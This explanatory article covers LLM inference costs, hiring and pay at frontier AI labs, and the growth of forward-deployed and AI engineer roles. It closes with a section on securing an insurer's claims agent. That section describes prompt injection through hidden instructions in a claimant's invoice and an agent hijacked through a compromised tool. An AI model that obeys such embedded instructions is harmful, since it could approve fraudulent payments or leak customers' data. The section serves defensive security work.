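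Quantisation means storing a model's numbers less precisely. With 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.5 would take about 2,080 gigabytes, more than fits on three servers of eight H100s. With four bits it would take about 520 gigabytes plus some scaling factors, and fit on one server. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software divides the numbers into small groups and gives each group its own scaling factor. Baronio and colleagues produced training attempts two to three times as fast with four-bit numbers as with 8-bit or 16-bit ones. Too much rounding can ruin a model, so engineers have to repeat their tests after each change.

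Distillation is useful here too, because a small model is often enough for a single task. Cursor used a version of this to speed up Composer 2, training extra layers to predict the main model's next tokens. These layers propose several tokens at once, and the main model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one.

Batching means processing many requests together. To produce one token, a chip has to read the parameters it uses from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, and a 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits, so the chip can produce at most about 120 tokens a second for one user. If it serves 64 users together, each read of the parameters produces a token for every user, so the chip could produce over 7,000 tokens a second in total, though other limits usually keep it below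 that.

The most specialised work is writing kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out each calculation. Cursor's engineers write their own, and they found that a faster, less exact form of division in one kernel made training fail after roughly a hundred steps.

Few companies run enough chips to justify hiring someone for this. An engineer who doubles the output of a $20-an-hour server saves about $88,000 a year if the company has enough work to fill it. That might not cover the engineer's pay, but across a hundred servers the saving is $8.8 million. Most of the employers are therefore model developers, clouds and inference providers, which run models for others. Fireworks AI, for example, ran the inference for Composer 2's reinforcement learning. A few large users, such as Cursor and Cognition, also employ people to do this work.

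### When running your own server pays

Suppose the insurer rents a server with eight chips for $20 an hour, or $480 a day, to run an open-weight model. At $1 per million tokens, the same money would buy 480 million tokens from an API. The insurer breaks even only if its server processes that many tokens every day, an average of about 5,600 a second.

The insurer's claims agent uses about 27 million tokens a day, less than 6% of the break-even volume. The insurer would pay about $17.50 per million tokens on its own server, instead of $1. If each of the two million issues Fin handles a week took 20,000 tokens, Fin would use 5.7 billion tokens a day, about twelve times the break-even volume.

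Idle time matters because the server costs the same whether or not anyone is using it. The cost of a token is:

**Cost per million tokens = hourly price ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full capacity × share of capacity used)**

If the server can process 10,000 tokens a second, its full capacity is 36 million tokens an hour.

| Share of capacity used | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.56 |
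| 56% | $1.00 |
| 25% | $2.22 |
| 10% | $5.56 |

A company whose staff use the server only during a 40-hour working week uses at most 24% of its capacity. It could rent the server only in working hours, if the provider allows that, or save non-urgent claims to process overnight. An inference provider can keep its servers busy more easily because it serves many customers at once.

The $480 also leaves out staff and spare equipment. An engineer who costs $200,000 a year adds about $550 a day, which more than doubles the break-even volume. A backup server raises it further. A fair comparison also bases the API price on the company's own mix of tokens read and written, because providers usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Composer 2.5, for example, costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its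 Agent*.

Besides cost, the insurer might self-host because it has to keep medical records on machines it controls, or because it wants a model version that no supplier can withdraw. If it only wants to use an open-weight model, paying an inference provider per token will usually be cheaper than renting a server.

### How many training jobs this creates

There is no reliable count of the people who train language models outside the frontier developers, but the published cases suggest small teams. Ten people signed Cognition's account of SWE-1.6, and four people from two companies signed the account of the bug finder. BloombergGPT had nine authors. Intercom's AI group has 50 people, according to its current product page, but they include designers and product managers who don't train models.

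If 100 companies had teams of 10 to 60 people, they would employ between 1,000 and 6,000 people in total. The number of companies is a guess, so this total only indicates the rough scale. It excludes the machine-learning engineers who build fraud detectors and other small predictive models, who are probably far more numerous. Bloomberg alone has more than 400 AI engineers, though it doesn't say how many of them train language models.

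Most companies building agents probably have no team that trains models, since most of the projects that Pan and colleagues studied used models as supplied. The number of training jobs could still grow, since Intercom reported in March 2026 that its competitors were starting to hire people to train models. But services such as Tinker let a smaller team do the same work. Someone who wants to train models outside the frontier developers has the best chance of finding work at a company that handles one kind of task millions of times and can quickly tell whether each attempt succeeded.

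## Which jobs the model developers are filling

Even at frontier developers, most advertised jobs do not involve training models. In March 2026, research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up about 30% at each. These shares come from Denain and Hutcheson's 2026 paper for Epoch AI, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, which is based on the careers pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Job seekers can read the same pages, but can easily misread them.

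### What the openings were for

Denain and Hutcheson use "go-to-market" for everyone who helps sell the product. This includes engineers who help customers use the product, with titles such as solutions architect, AI success engineer and forward-deployed engineer.

| Share of openings | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
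| All go-to-market roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Technical roles helping customers adopt the product | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Remaining go-to-market roles | 12% | 20% | 7% | 11% |
| Research | Not given | 12% | Not given | 7% |

According to the study, OpenAI had 21 openings in chip development, which were 3% of its list. The full list therefore had about 700 openings, including about 50 in research and 120 in technical roles helping customers. Because the 3% is rounded, the list could have had 600 to 840 openings, including 40 to 60 in research.

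Anthropic had fewer openings, roughly 430 by the middle of 2026, according to the job board Zero G Talent. If research was still 12% of them, Anthropic also had about 50 research openings.

To sell their products, Anthropic was looking mostly for conventional sales and marketing staff, while OpenAI was looking mostly for engineers to work with customers. Fast-growing revenue could explain the extra salespeople at both. Denain and Hutcheson think the growth in technical roles also shows that customers have trouble making full use of what they buy.

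An engineer at the insurer who wanted to join OpenAI in March would have found more than twice as many openings for helping customers as for doing research. Experience with insurance claims would also count for more in the customer jobs than in research. The list of openings leaves out jobs at the separate deployment companies that developers have set up to do similar work.

### How to read a careers page

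The shares depend on how someone sorts the jobs. Denain and Hutcheson give examples of their categories but not a full set of rules. lindsaysnewsletter lists its rules in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, which counts openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and used the coding agent Claude Code to sort them. One group combines sales, marketing, partnerships, solutions architects and forward-deployed engineers. Research includes alignment (making models behave as intended) and interpretability (studying how they work inside).

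That count put go-to-market roles at about 40% for both Anthropic and OpenAI. It found seven research openings at OpenAI, compared with the 50 or so implied by Denain and Hutcheson. OpenAI may have added research jobs between the two counts, but the gap is large enough that different sorting rules probably explain some of it. A third count, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, found 195 go-to-market openings at OpenAI in May 2026, or 29% of its list. Go-to-market roles are therefore fairly clearly a large part of OpenAI's hiring, but the research share is much less certain.

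Google DeepMind lists a very different mix of jobs, with 36% of openings in research and 6% in go-to-market roles in the newsletter's count. But Google's existing sales staff sell DeepMind's models, and their jobs are listed elsewhere, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether Google as a whole puts more of its effort into research.

Job titles can mislead too, so the duties in a posting are a better guide to whether a job involves training. One OpenAI opening is for a "Research Engineer, Retrieval & Search, Applied Engineering", where "Research Engineer" suggests model training but "Applied Engineering" suggests product work. A "Software Engineer, Collective Communication" sounds unrelated to research, but collective communication is how thousands of chips exchange results during a training run.

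Job postings also don't measure how many people a company hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one posting for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a tracker of job postings, listed 749 openings at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. One of them, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that when a posting stays open that long, it usually means high standards, poor pay or a lack of willing candidates. The posting could equally be a standing advertisement for a team that hires all the time. An applicant can ask the recruiter how many people the team has hired through the posting and how many more it wants.

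The share of openings in one type of job can fall while the number of those openings rises. Suppose a developer has 300 openings, 15% of them in research, and a year later has 700, 7% of them in research. The research share has fallen by more than half, but the number of research openings has risen from 45 to 49.

Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, called Frontier Lab Hiring, which it last updated on 25 November 2026. Unlike a single visit to a careers page, the archive can show when a job first appeared and whether the company took it down and posted it again.

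### Jobs that support training under other names

A training run depends on many people outside the research teams, including those who secure computing power. In March Anthropic was hiring a mechanical engineer to direct outside firms' cooling designs, someone to manage the partners that deliver its data centres, and three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts. OpenAI's chip openings were mostly for engineers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that ByteDance wanted a specialist in making inference faster on Nvidia chips and, for another opening, preferred people who had worked with Chinese chips. MiniMax wanted people to help build its own data centres.

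Other teams build training environments for reinforcement learning, such as the practice copy of the claims system that the insurer would need. Anthropic's Environment Scaling team builds environments and manages the suppliers of others. Its Universes team builds very realistic environments for long tasks. OpenAI's Synthetic RL team, which does call its staff researchers, works on simulators, artificial feedback and self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself. These teams may have a use for people with experience outside AI, because someone has to know what a good result looks like in each simulated job.

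Models also learn from examples and judgements that people produce. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for this work at xAI and no dedicated labelling roles at the other three developers. The others also use a lot of human labelling, but tend to outsource it or hire less visibly. Many of the people who prepare training data therefore work for contractors, and their jobs do not appear on the developers' careers pages.

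Anthropic also hires specialists in particular kinds of harm to test models before release and help strengthen the safeguards. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that these jobs pay in the mid-to-upper $200,000s.

### How many people train frontier models

Openings show which jobs a company wants to add, so they are a poor guide to who already works there. The most reliable headcount comes from Anthropic's share filing. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

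Technical teams make up 56% of Anthropic's staff, down from 61%, according to the company's study of its own workforce, reported in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді*. That is about 3,000 people, a reasonable upper limit for the number who work on training, since technical teams also include people who build products and keep them secure.

Applying the 12% research share of openings to the whole staff gives about 640 people, which is probably too low. Go-to-market roles have been growing as a share of openings, so researchers are likely to be a larger share of existing staff than of openings. The 12% may also leave out many of the people who run the training machines and build the environments. But some researchers study finished models and do not train new ones. A quarter of the staff, or roughly 1,300 people, is a plausible middle figure, though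 it is a guess.

Staff at the other leading developers are harder to count. OpenAI's staff numbers come out only sporadically, so Epoch AI fills the gaps by assuming that recent growth continued. Google DeepMind's headcount isn't directly comparable, because many of the support staff it relies on work elsewhere in Google.

If OpenAI and Google each have about as many people working on training as Anthropic, the three together have around 4,000, with a range of roughly 2,000 to 9,000. The range covers only the uncertainty about Anthropic's number. The numbers at OpenAI and Google could be very different, and either company could have twice as many people on this work as Anthropic.

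The ten to twenty developers behind the leaders range from Poolside, with fewer than 70 researchers, to companies as large as Meta and ByteDance. If they average 200 people each, they employ another 2,000 to 4,000. That would bring the worldwide total to between 6,000 and 8,000. The true number could easily be half or double that, but even at the high end this is a very small occupation.

### Pay

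Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter, according to its accounts. For 5,300 people, that is about $108,000 per person per month, which supports the headline of Hale (2026), *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

Most of that average is stock, and a few very large awards can raise it a lot, so it is not a typical monthly salary. The non-stock part is a little over $430,000 a year per person, which may include benefits and payroll taxes. In the first half of 2026, stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier and cash pay by $510 million, so an employee's total depends heavily on the value of the shares.

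It also depends on when the employee joined, because early staff received their shares when the company was worth much less. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). That is plausible because the company tripled in size in a year, so at least two-thirds of its staff must have joined during that year.

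Posted pay ranges are a better guide for an applicant, though they may leave out stock. A London research residency for experienced technical people moving into AI safety research pays at a rate of £265,000 to £375,000 a year, though placements last only six weeks to six months, according to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026). Some jobs outside research also pay well. Anthropic advertised $295,000 to $345,000 for someone to write for its executives, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Lists Executive Communications Writer Role With Salary Up to $345,000* (2026).

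Fortune (2025) reported that some developers were using strict noncompete terms, which limit employees' ability to work for a rival after they leave, to keep their best researchers. Applicants should read those terms before comparing salaries.

### Experience

American developers ask for far more experience than Chinese ones. Wu, Denain and Ho compared technical postings at ten companies in June 2026 and found that the average minimum requirement was 5.5 years at the American companies and 1.6 years at the Chinese ones. Part of the gap comes from counting Chinese campus-recruitment postings as requiring no experience, but the Chinese average is still only 3.4 years among postings that give an explicit figure.

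Campus postings account for nearly 20% of the engineering openings at the Chinese developers. ByteDance has a programme called Top Seed for students and recent graduates, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company hires for ability instead of experience. Most of these jobs are in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai.

In the United States, the best data on junior hiring come from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the junior share of the company's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, as its use of AI agents grew. The junior share of all its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

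The number of junior technical staff at Anthropic has still grown, although new graduates are competing for a much smaller share of the openings. If technical teams were 61% of the company's 940 employees at the end of 2024, and 21% of those people were junior, it had about 120 junior technical staff. The same calculation for September 2026 gives just over 400.

AI is probably one reason for the change. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of it, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). But a famous company that pays this well can also attract as many experienced engineers as it wants. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agents and was about to sell shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level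 Hiring* (2026), citing a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it.

Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and the ability to write code. For an applicant without years of experience, a project they planned, built and tested themselves is probably better evidence of those qualities than a list of programming languages.

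## Finding the jobs outside the model developers

Far more people build AI products than train frontier models. About 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026, according to *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is under 1% of American employment, but dozens of times the 6,000 to 8,000 people who may be training frontier models worldwide. The figure covers AI development in general, so it probably includes many people who build fraud detectors and other small models.

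No one has a good count of the people who work specifically with language models. The best hiring data cover two titles, AI engineer and forward-deployed engineer, and both sets of numbers are easy to misread.

### Counting AI engineers

LinkedIn counted 639,000 AI-related job postings in the United States between 2023 and 2025, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. Of these, 75,000 (12%) were for AI engineers, or about 25,000 a year.

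Much of the rest is probably not engineering. Data annotators accounted for 774,000 of the 1.3 million new AI jobs worldwide in LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026). Annotators label the examples that developers use to train and test models, and their median listed pay in the United States is $51,000, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). A headline about hundreds of thousands of new AI jobs is therefore poor evidence of demand for people who can build an insurer's claims agent.

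The 75,000 figure is rough. CBS News describes the American total as postings, while Digital Today describes it as jobs created, based on LinkedIn's hiring data, and the two can differ a lot. LinkedIn also seems to define the job more broadly than usual. Kory Kantenga, its head of economics for the Americas, told CBS News that the work "comes down to building models", so the count may include people who train models as well as those who build products on top of them.

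Technology companies hire the most AI engineers, followed by financial services companies, including insurers. Defence contractors, universities and consulting firms also advertise for them.

Estimates of AI's share of all job postings vary even more, because they measure different things. At the end of April 2026, 5.4% of American postings contained AI-related terms, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026). LinkedIn's share of AI-related postings was 3.4% in 2025, up from 1.6% in 2023. CSET puts AI development at less than 1% of postings. A posting for an accountant who can use a chatbot could count towards Indeed's figure but not CSET's.

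### Why the growth rates mislead

Postings for forward-deployed engineers on the job site Indeed rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 in April 2026, according to Business Insider figures cited in Exponent's career guide *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026). The guide describes this increase of 4,687 postings as a 729% surge, but the percentage is so high partly because there were few postings to begin with.

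All software development postings on Indeed grew by only 14% over the same year, according to Fortune (2026). But software development still added more postings than the forward-deployed role, which grew by 729%, if it started with at least 33,500. It very probably did, since CSET counted 331,445 postings for AI development alone in 2025, or nearly 28,000 a month.

More than 47% of the software postings on Indeed now mention AI. Even starting from the minimum of 33,500 postings, growth of 14% would give about 38,000, and about 18,000 of those would mention AI, more than three times the number of postings for forward-deployed engineers. Many of the 18,000 may only ask for experience with coding agents, but an applicant who searches only for "forward-deployed engineer" will miss a lot of relevant work.

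Other companies that collect job advertisements found similar growth. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports that, in Lightcast's data, postings for forward-deployed engineers rose more than 1,000% between January to August 2025 and the same months of 2026, while technology postings as a whole grew 13%. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* reports that active listings for the role rose from about 300 to more than 5,000 by early 2026. The United States has seven to eight million active listings at any time, so about one in 1,500 is for this role.

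Sources disagree about longer-term growth. Lightcast's figures show that postings in 2026 were more than 47 times their 2023 level and more than 11 times their 2025 level, which implies roughly fourfold growth between 2023 and 2025. LinkedIn reports 42-fold growth over those two years. The companies may be counting different things, and small differences in method can greatly change the growth rate when the starting number is tiny. The count of about 5,000 listings in spring 2026 is more reliable than these growth rates, because Indeed and LinkUp reached it separately.

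### The same job under different titles

Some of the growth comes from employers renaming existing jobs. In TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, Mahesh Kumar, marketing chief of the software company Acceldata, writes that some of the new recruits would previously have been field engineers, solution architects or technical consultants. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz calls this "title arbitrage", according to Fast Company Middle East.

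HackerRank, which makes tests for hiring programmers, lists a forward-deployed job in Bengaluru under sales, and the duties include leading demonstrations and pilots for possible customers. At the other extreme, the Singaporean telecoms company Singtel has forward-deployed engineers whom most companies would call AI engineers. So far they have built tools for Singtel's own human resources and marketing departments.

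Nobody knows how much of the growth is old jobs with a new name. If half of Indeed's 4,687 additional postings were relabelled, the number of postings would still have more than quadrupled. The count also misses some jobs, because some employers advertise the same work under other titles, such as "Senior AI Solutions Deployment Developer". LinkUp catches some of these by searching job descriptions as well as titles. An applicant can do the same with words such as "agents", "evaluation", "integration" and "customer".

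### What a forward-deployed engineer does

Palantir's first forward-deployed engineers worked with intelligence and defence agencies, which could not explain exactly what they needed, could not share their data freely and kept changing their requirements. LinkUp explains that ordinary consultants couldn't write production software, and ordinary product engineers couldn't work inside a classified environment. So Palantir sent engineers to learn the work and write the software on site. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) reports that Palantir called these engineers "Deltas" and had more of them than conventional software engineers until 2016. One former Delta worked on an Airbus assembly line.

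AI companies have revived the role because every customer's records and rules are different.

Suppose a vendor sends an engineer to the insurer to build an agent for water damage claims. The engineer starts by sitting with claims handlers to learn how they make decisions and which regulations apply. Together they choose one process that is common enough to be worth automating. The engineer then builds a trial version and runs it on closed claims.

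If the trial goes well, the engineer connects the agent to the policy database and matches the insurer's data fields to the product's. The engineer then tests the agent's accuracy and agrees with managers on how confident it must be before it can act without a person. The project can stall here, because a company may like the trial but still refuse to let the software make decisions. After the launch, the engineer fixes faults, trains staff and turns any reusable code into templates for the next customer.

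A posting by Oscilar, which sells fraud detection and compliance software to financial institutions, covers nearly all of these steps. The job also includes looking for opportunities to sell the customer more.

*The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026) reports that projects take from six weeks to six months. An OpenAI engineer in Singapore took six weeks to build a sports site where users can ask when the next football match is. A Google engineer there has worked on safety limits for a bank's AI products and customer service agents.

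How much programming forward-deployed engineers do depends on the employer. At the payments company Ramp, they spend time in the product teams and help decide what to build. At Lindy, which sells a platform for AI agents, they help customers maintain their automated processes and act as technical consultants. From a Google Cloud advertisement, Orosz estimated in a later newsletter, *The Pulse*, that the job was about 25% coding, 50% integration and 25% meetings and looking after the customer. This is one experienced observer's guess, but an applicant could ask an interviewer for the same breakdown. Travel also varies. Palantir expects engineers to spend about a quarter of their time with customers, and the healthcare company Commure expects up to half.

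### Pay

The median advertised salary for a forward-deployed engineer is more than $188,000, about 30% higher than the median of about $145,000 for a software engineer, according to Lightcast's data. Telecom Live's *As layoffs across technology industry cross over a lakh* (2026) gives a range of $170,000 to over $200,000 for forward-deployed engineers.

Some of that premium probably comes from experience, because the two medians cover people at different levels and in different cities. A junior forward-deployed job at Google has a base salary of $102,000 to $145,000, plus a bonus and stock. The top of that base range only reaches the median for software engineers. Oscilar asks for at least five years of technical work with customers and pays $120,000 to $140,000. Some forward-deployed roles at Anthropic pay up to $400,000.

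There is less evidence on pay for AI engineers. Axios reports a median listed salary of $223,000 for a "member of technical staff", but AI labs often give that title to people who also do research. For an AI engineer at an insurer, the $145,000 median for software engineers is probably a better starting point, plus something extra for anyone who has already deployed an agent.

### Who is building the teams

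Five large companies committed about $9.75 billion to forward-deployed engineering within 12 months, according to a tally by the investor Tunguz.

| Company | How it organises the work | Money committed | Known staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate Deployment Company | $4 billion | About 150 people from the acquisition of Tomoro |
| Microsoft | Internal unit | $2.5 billion | 6,000 people planned |
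| Anthropic | Separate venture with investment firms | $1.5 billion | No figure |
| AWS | Internal unit | $1 billion | Thousands of engineers planned |
| Google Cloud | Internal unit within its sales organisation | $0.75 billion | No figure |

OpenAI announced its Deployment Company in May 2026. SmarterX's *OpenAI and Google Are Hiring Consultants Who Code, Fueling 800% Growth* reports that the investors include the private equity firms TPG and Advent, and that the consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey are also involved. Storyboard18's *OpenAI, Anthropic hire engineers who can code and communicate with customers* reports that in 2025 OpenAI had planned a team of about 50 forward-deployed engineers. Its purchase of Tomoro, a British AI consultancy, added about 150 more.

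Anthropic's venture has money from Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. It aims to bring Claude into mid-sized companies, which could include the insurer. Constantin (2026) reports in *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers* that AWS announced its unit in June. AWS wants to share projects with the consulting and technology firms that already resell its services. An AWS director quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead* says these partners bring existing relationships and knowledge of the industry.

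Orosz thinks engineers who join the separate companies that OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up will probably not receive shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas Google hires its engineers directly and gives them Google stock. Engineers in a separate company may also have less influence on the product. Orosz thinks the role is becoming hard to distinguish from consulting.

The consultancies are building teams too. PwC supplies forward-deployed engineers in partnership with Palantir, and Accenture has set up a practice with Microsoft, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. Cognizant's new unit for Europe, the Middle East and Africa has a target of 5,000 certified engineers. It could meet part of that target by retraining current staff, so there may be fewer than 5,000 vacancies. Forrester argues that software vendors can supply hundreds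 of engineers and only the largest consultancies can supply thousands. Microsoft's plan for 6,000 people would prove that wrong if most of them work inside customers' organisations.

If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and travel, the $9.75 billion would pay for about 11,000 engineers for three years. The companies will spend some of the money on acquisitions and managers, but fees from customers could pay for more engineers.

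### India and Singapore

Postings for forward-deployed engineers in India were 19 times higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to an Indeed report described in IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026). Indeed says demand eased after June, with the year-on-year increase falling to nearly 16-fold in July and just over sixfold in August, but two months are too few to show whether the boom is ending. IANS does not give the number of postings, so the 19-fold rise could mean a few hundred jobs or many thousands.

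Average base pay in India is about 1.2 million rupees a year, or roughly $13,000. HackerRank's job in Bengaluru pays 3 million to 4.5 million rupees, so the employer can matter more than the job title. Most of the advertised jobs are in large cities such as Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Mumbai, and some are remote.

Singapore had more than 400 active listings in 2025, up from 80 in 2024, according to the recruitment agency Randstad. Lee found at least 35 openings on the main job sites and company pages on 12 June 2026. The 400 probably accumulated over a whole year, so the lower figure better reflects how many jobs someone could apply for on one day. OpenAI also plans to hire or train 200 forward-deployed engineers in Singapore over the next few years, and the data company Databricks wants to add more than 30 to its team of about 30.

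Randstad puts mid-career pay in Singapore at 120,000 Singapore dollars or more a year, compared with at least 90,000 for a software engineer. But Singtel's posting starts at 5,000 a month (60,000 a year), while one at Databricks starts at 20,700 a month (about 248,000 a year).

### Will companies hire their own engineers or use the vendors'?

Andrew Ng expects AI engineers to far outnumber forward-deployed engineers. In *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, he argues that a company might accept a few outside engineers but will want many more of its own employees on its projects. He says his own organisations hire both and have far more AI engineers. Ng founded a company that teaches AI skills, so he benefits if more people want to become AI engineers.

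His other argument is that vendors' engineers can cause lock-in, which means that a customer finds it too costly to change supplier.

For the insurer, the price of the model is a small part of this. Its claims agent costs about $10,000 a year in model fees. If two engineers, each paid $200,000 a year, needed three months to rebuild the agent for another vendor, the work would cost $100,000. The insurer would save $5,000 a year by switching to a rival that charged half as much, so it would need 20 years to recover the cost. Lock-in would hurt the insurer much more if a rival's model made fewer mistakes on large claims and it couldn't adopt that model.

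The insurer can reduce the risk by signing a contract, before the vendor's engineer arrives, that gives it ownership of the harness code and the test cases. Its engineers could then run those tests on a rival's model every few months. The insurer would need to employ at least one or two AI engineers for this, which supports Ng's view.

Vendors have the opposite incentive. According to Illinois Tech's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?*, Andreessen Horowitz argues that the AI companies most likely to win will accept lower profits at first and do the installation work themselves. Their software then becomes indispensable, as Salesforce's and Workday's did when companies moved to the cloud. The firm calls this advantage a "moat", and it depends on the same difficulty of switching that worries Ng. Salesforce lends forward-deployed engineers to selected customers for free and calls this an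 investment in them. An insurer that accepts such an offer should expect the vendor to try to recover the cost later.

LinkedIn's worldwide figures are the best available test of Ng's prediction because they measure both jobs in the same way. Between 2023 and 2025, at least 177,000 of the new jobs went to AI engineers. At most 49,000 went to forward-deployed engineers, including product managers who do similar work, which makes the ratio at least 3.6 to one.

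This supports Ng, with two reservations. Technology companies hire the most AI engineers, so many of the 177,000 must work for vendors instead of building systems for an insurer or a bank. The forward-deployed role also grew 42-fold between 2023 and 2025, compared with 13-fold for AI engineers. If it kept gaining at that rate, it could catch up in a little over two years, but that seems unlikely. Growth of 42-fold is hard to repeat from a larger base, and the vendors' $9.75 billion would pay for fewer engineers than the number of US AI engineer postings in a typical recent year.

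Kumar gives another reason to doubt that vendors will keep doing most of the work. If each project produces reusable connectors and tests, the next customer should need less help, so demand for embedded engineers should fall as products mature. His company sells software, and he may be too optimistic about how quickly this will happen. Old claims systems differ so much that a connector built for one insurer may be of little use at another. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, expects vendors, consultancies and most mid-sized and large companies to hire people with these skills. That is the most plausible outcome for the next few years, with vendors' engineers often building the first version and the customer's own staff running and changing it.

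Ng also expects the AI engineer's job to split into specialisms, as software engineering split into fields such as mobile development and data engineering. His guesses include engineers who specialise in evaluations, harnesses, data for AI, or running language models in production. The Travelers opening for an engineer of agents and harnesses fits this, though one job title is weak evidence of a new profession. For now, Ng sees generalists creating a lot of value, so a newcomer can reasonably learn to build a whole agent first and specialise later.

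## Securing an application built on a language model

The insurer's claims agent reads letters and invoices from strangers, some of whom want money they aren't owed. Passwords, access rights and software updates matter as much here as in any other system. The model adds extra work because an outsider can influence it with text alone. No patch removes that weakness, so engineers have to limit the damage a manipulated model can do.

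### Why outside text can steer a model

A language model receives the insurer's instructions, the policy wording and the claimant's letter as one stream of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them together. Developers can mark the letter as data rather than instructions, and training can make the model more likely to treat it that way, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Prompt injection looks like an older attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, for example in the box for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never runs the surname. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models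 have no such separation and that there may never be a complete fix.

He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. To judge how bad an attack could be, the insurer can imagine a dishonest claimant using every tool the agent has. If the company could not tolerate the risk that remains after adding safeguards, a language model is probably unsuitable for the job.

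### Four common risks

A claimant can carry out a prompt injection without access to the insurer's systems by sending a repair invoice that contains a hidden instruction for the insurer's agent to read.

Data can leak without an attacker. The agent might retrieve the wrong file and quote one customer's medical history in a letter to another.

Excessive permissions increase the damage from every other failure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

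Third-party components, such as a ready-made connector to a calendar or a payment service, add code that the insurer didn't write. Attackers publish malicious tools under names close to those of real ones, and some tools load new code after a company has approved them. A tool's description can also be a risk, because the model reads it when choosing a tool.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community of security specialists, regularly ranks the top ten security risks for applications built on language models. The 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, excessive agency (too many tools or permissions, or too much independence) third, and supply chain risks fourth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

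Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not be in the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to companies working hard to prevent attacks, so that few succeed and become public. That is plausible, but attacks may also be rarer than specialists fear, or victims may not notice them, as could happen with the claims agent, where a successful attack would look like an ordinary payment.

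The evidence on permissions is firmer. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says it is the risk on which experts and the incident data agree most clearly. His company sells protection for agents, but developers can act on his point by removing permissions, which costs much less than buying a product.

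### Why a filter isn't enough

The obvious defence is a filter that scans each document for hidden instructions and blocks the suspicious ones. Suppose that it misses 1% of hostile documents, and that the insurer receives 500 of them in a year, or one for every 400 claims. If p is the share that the filter misses and n is the number of hostile documents,

**chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

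| Share of hostile documents missed | Chance that at least one of 500 gets through |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 5% |

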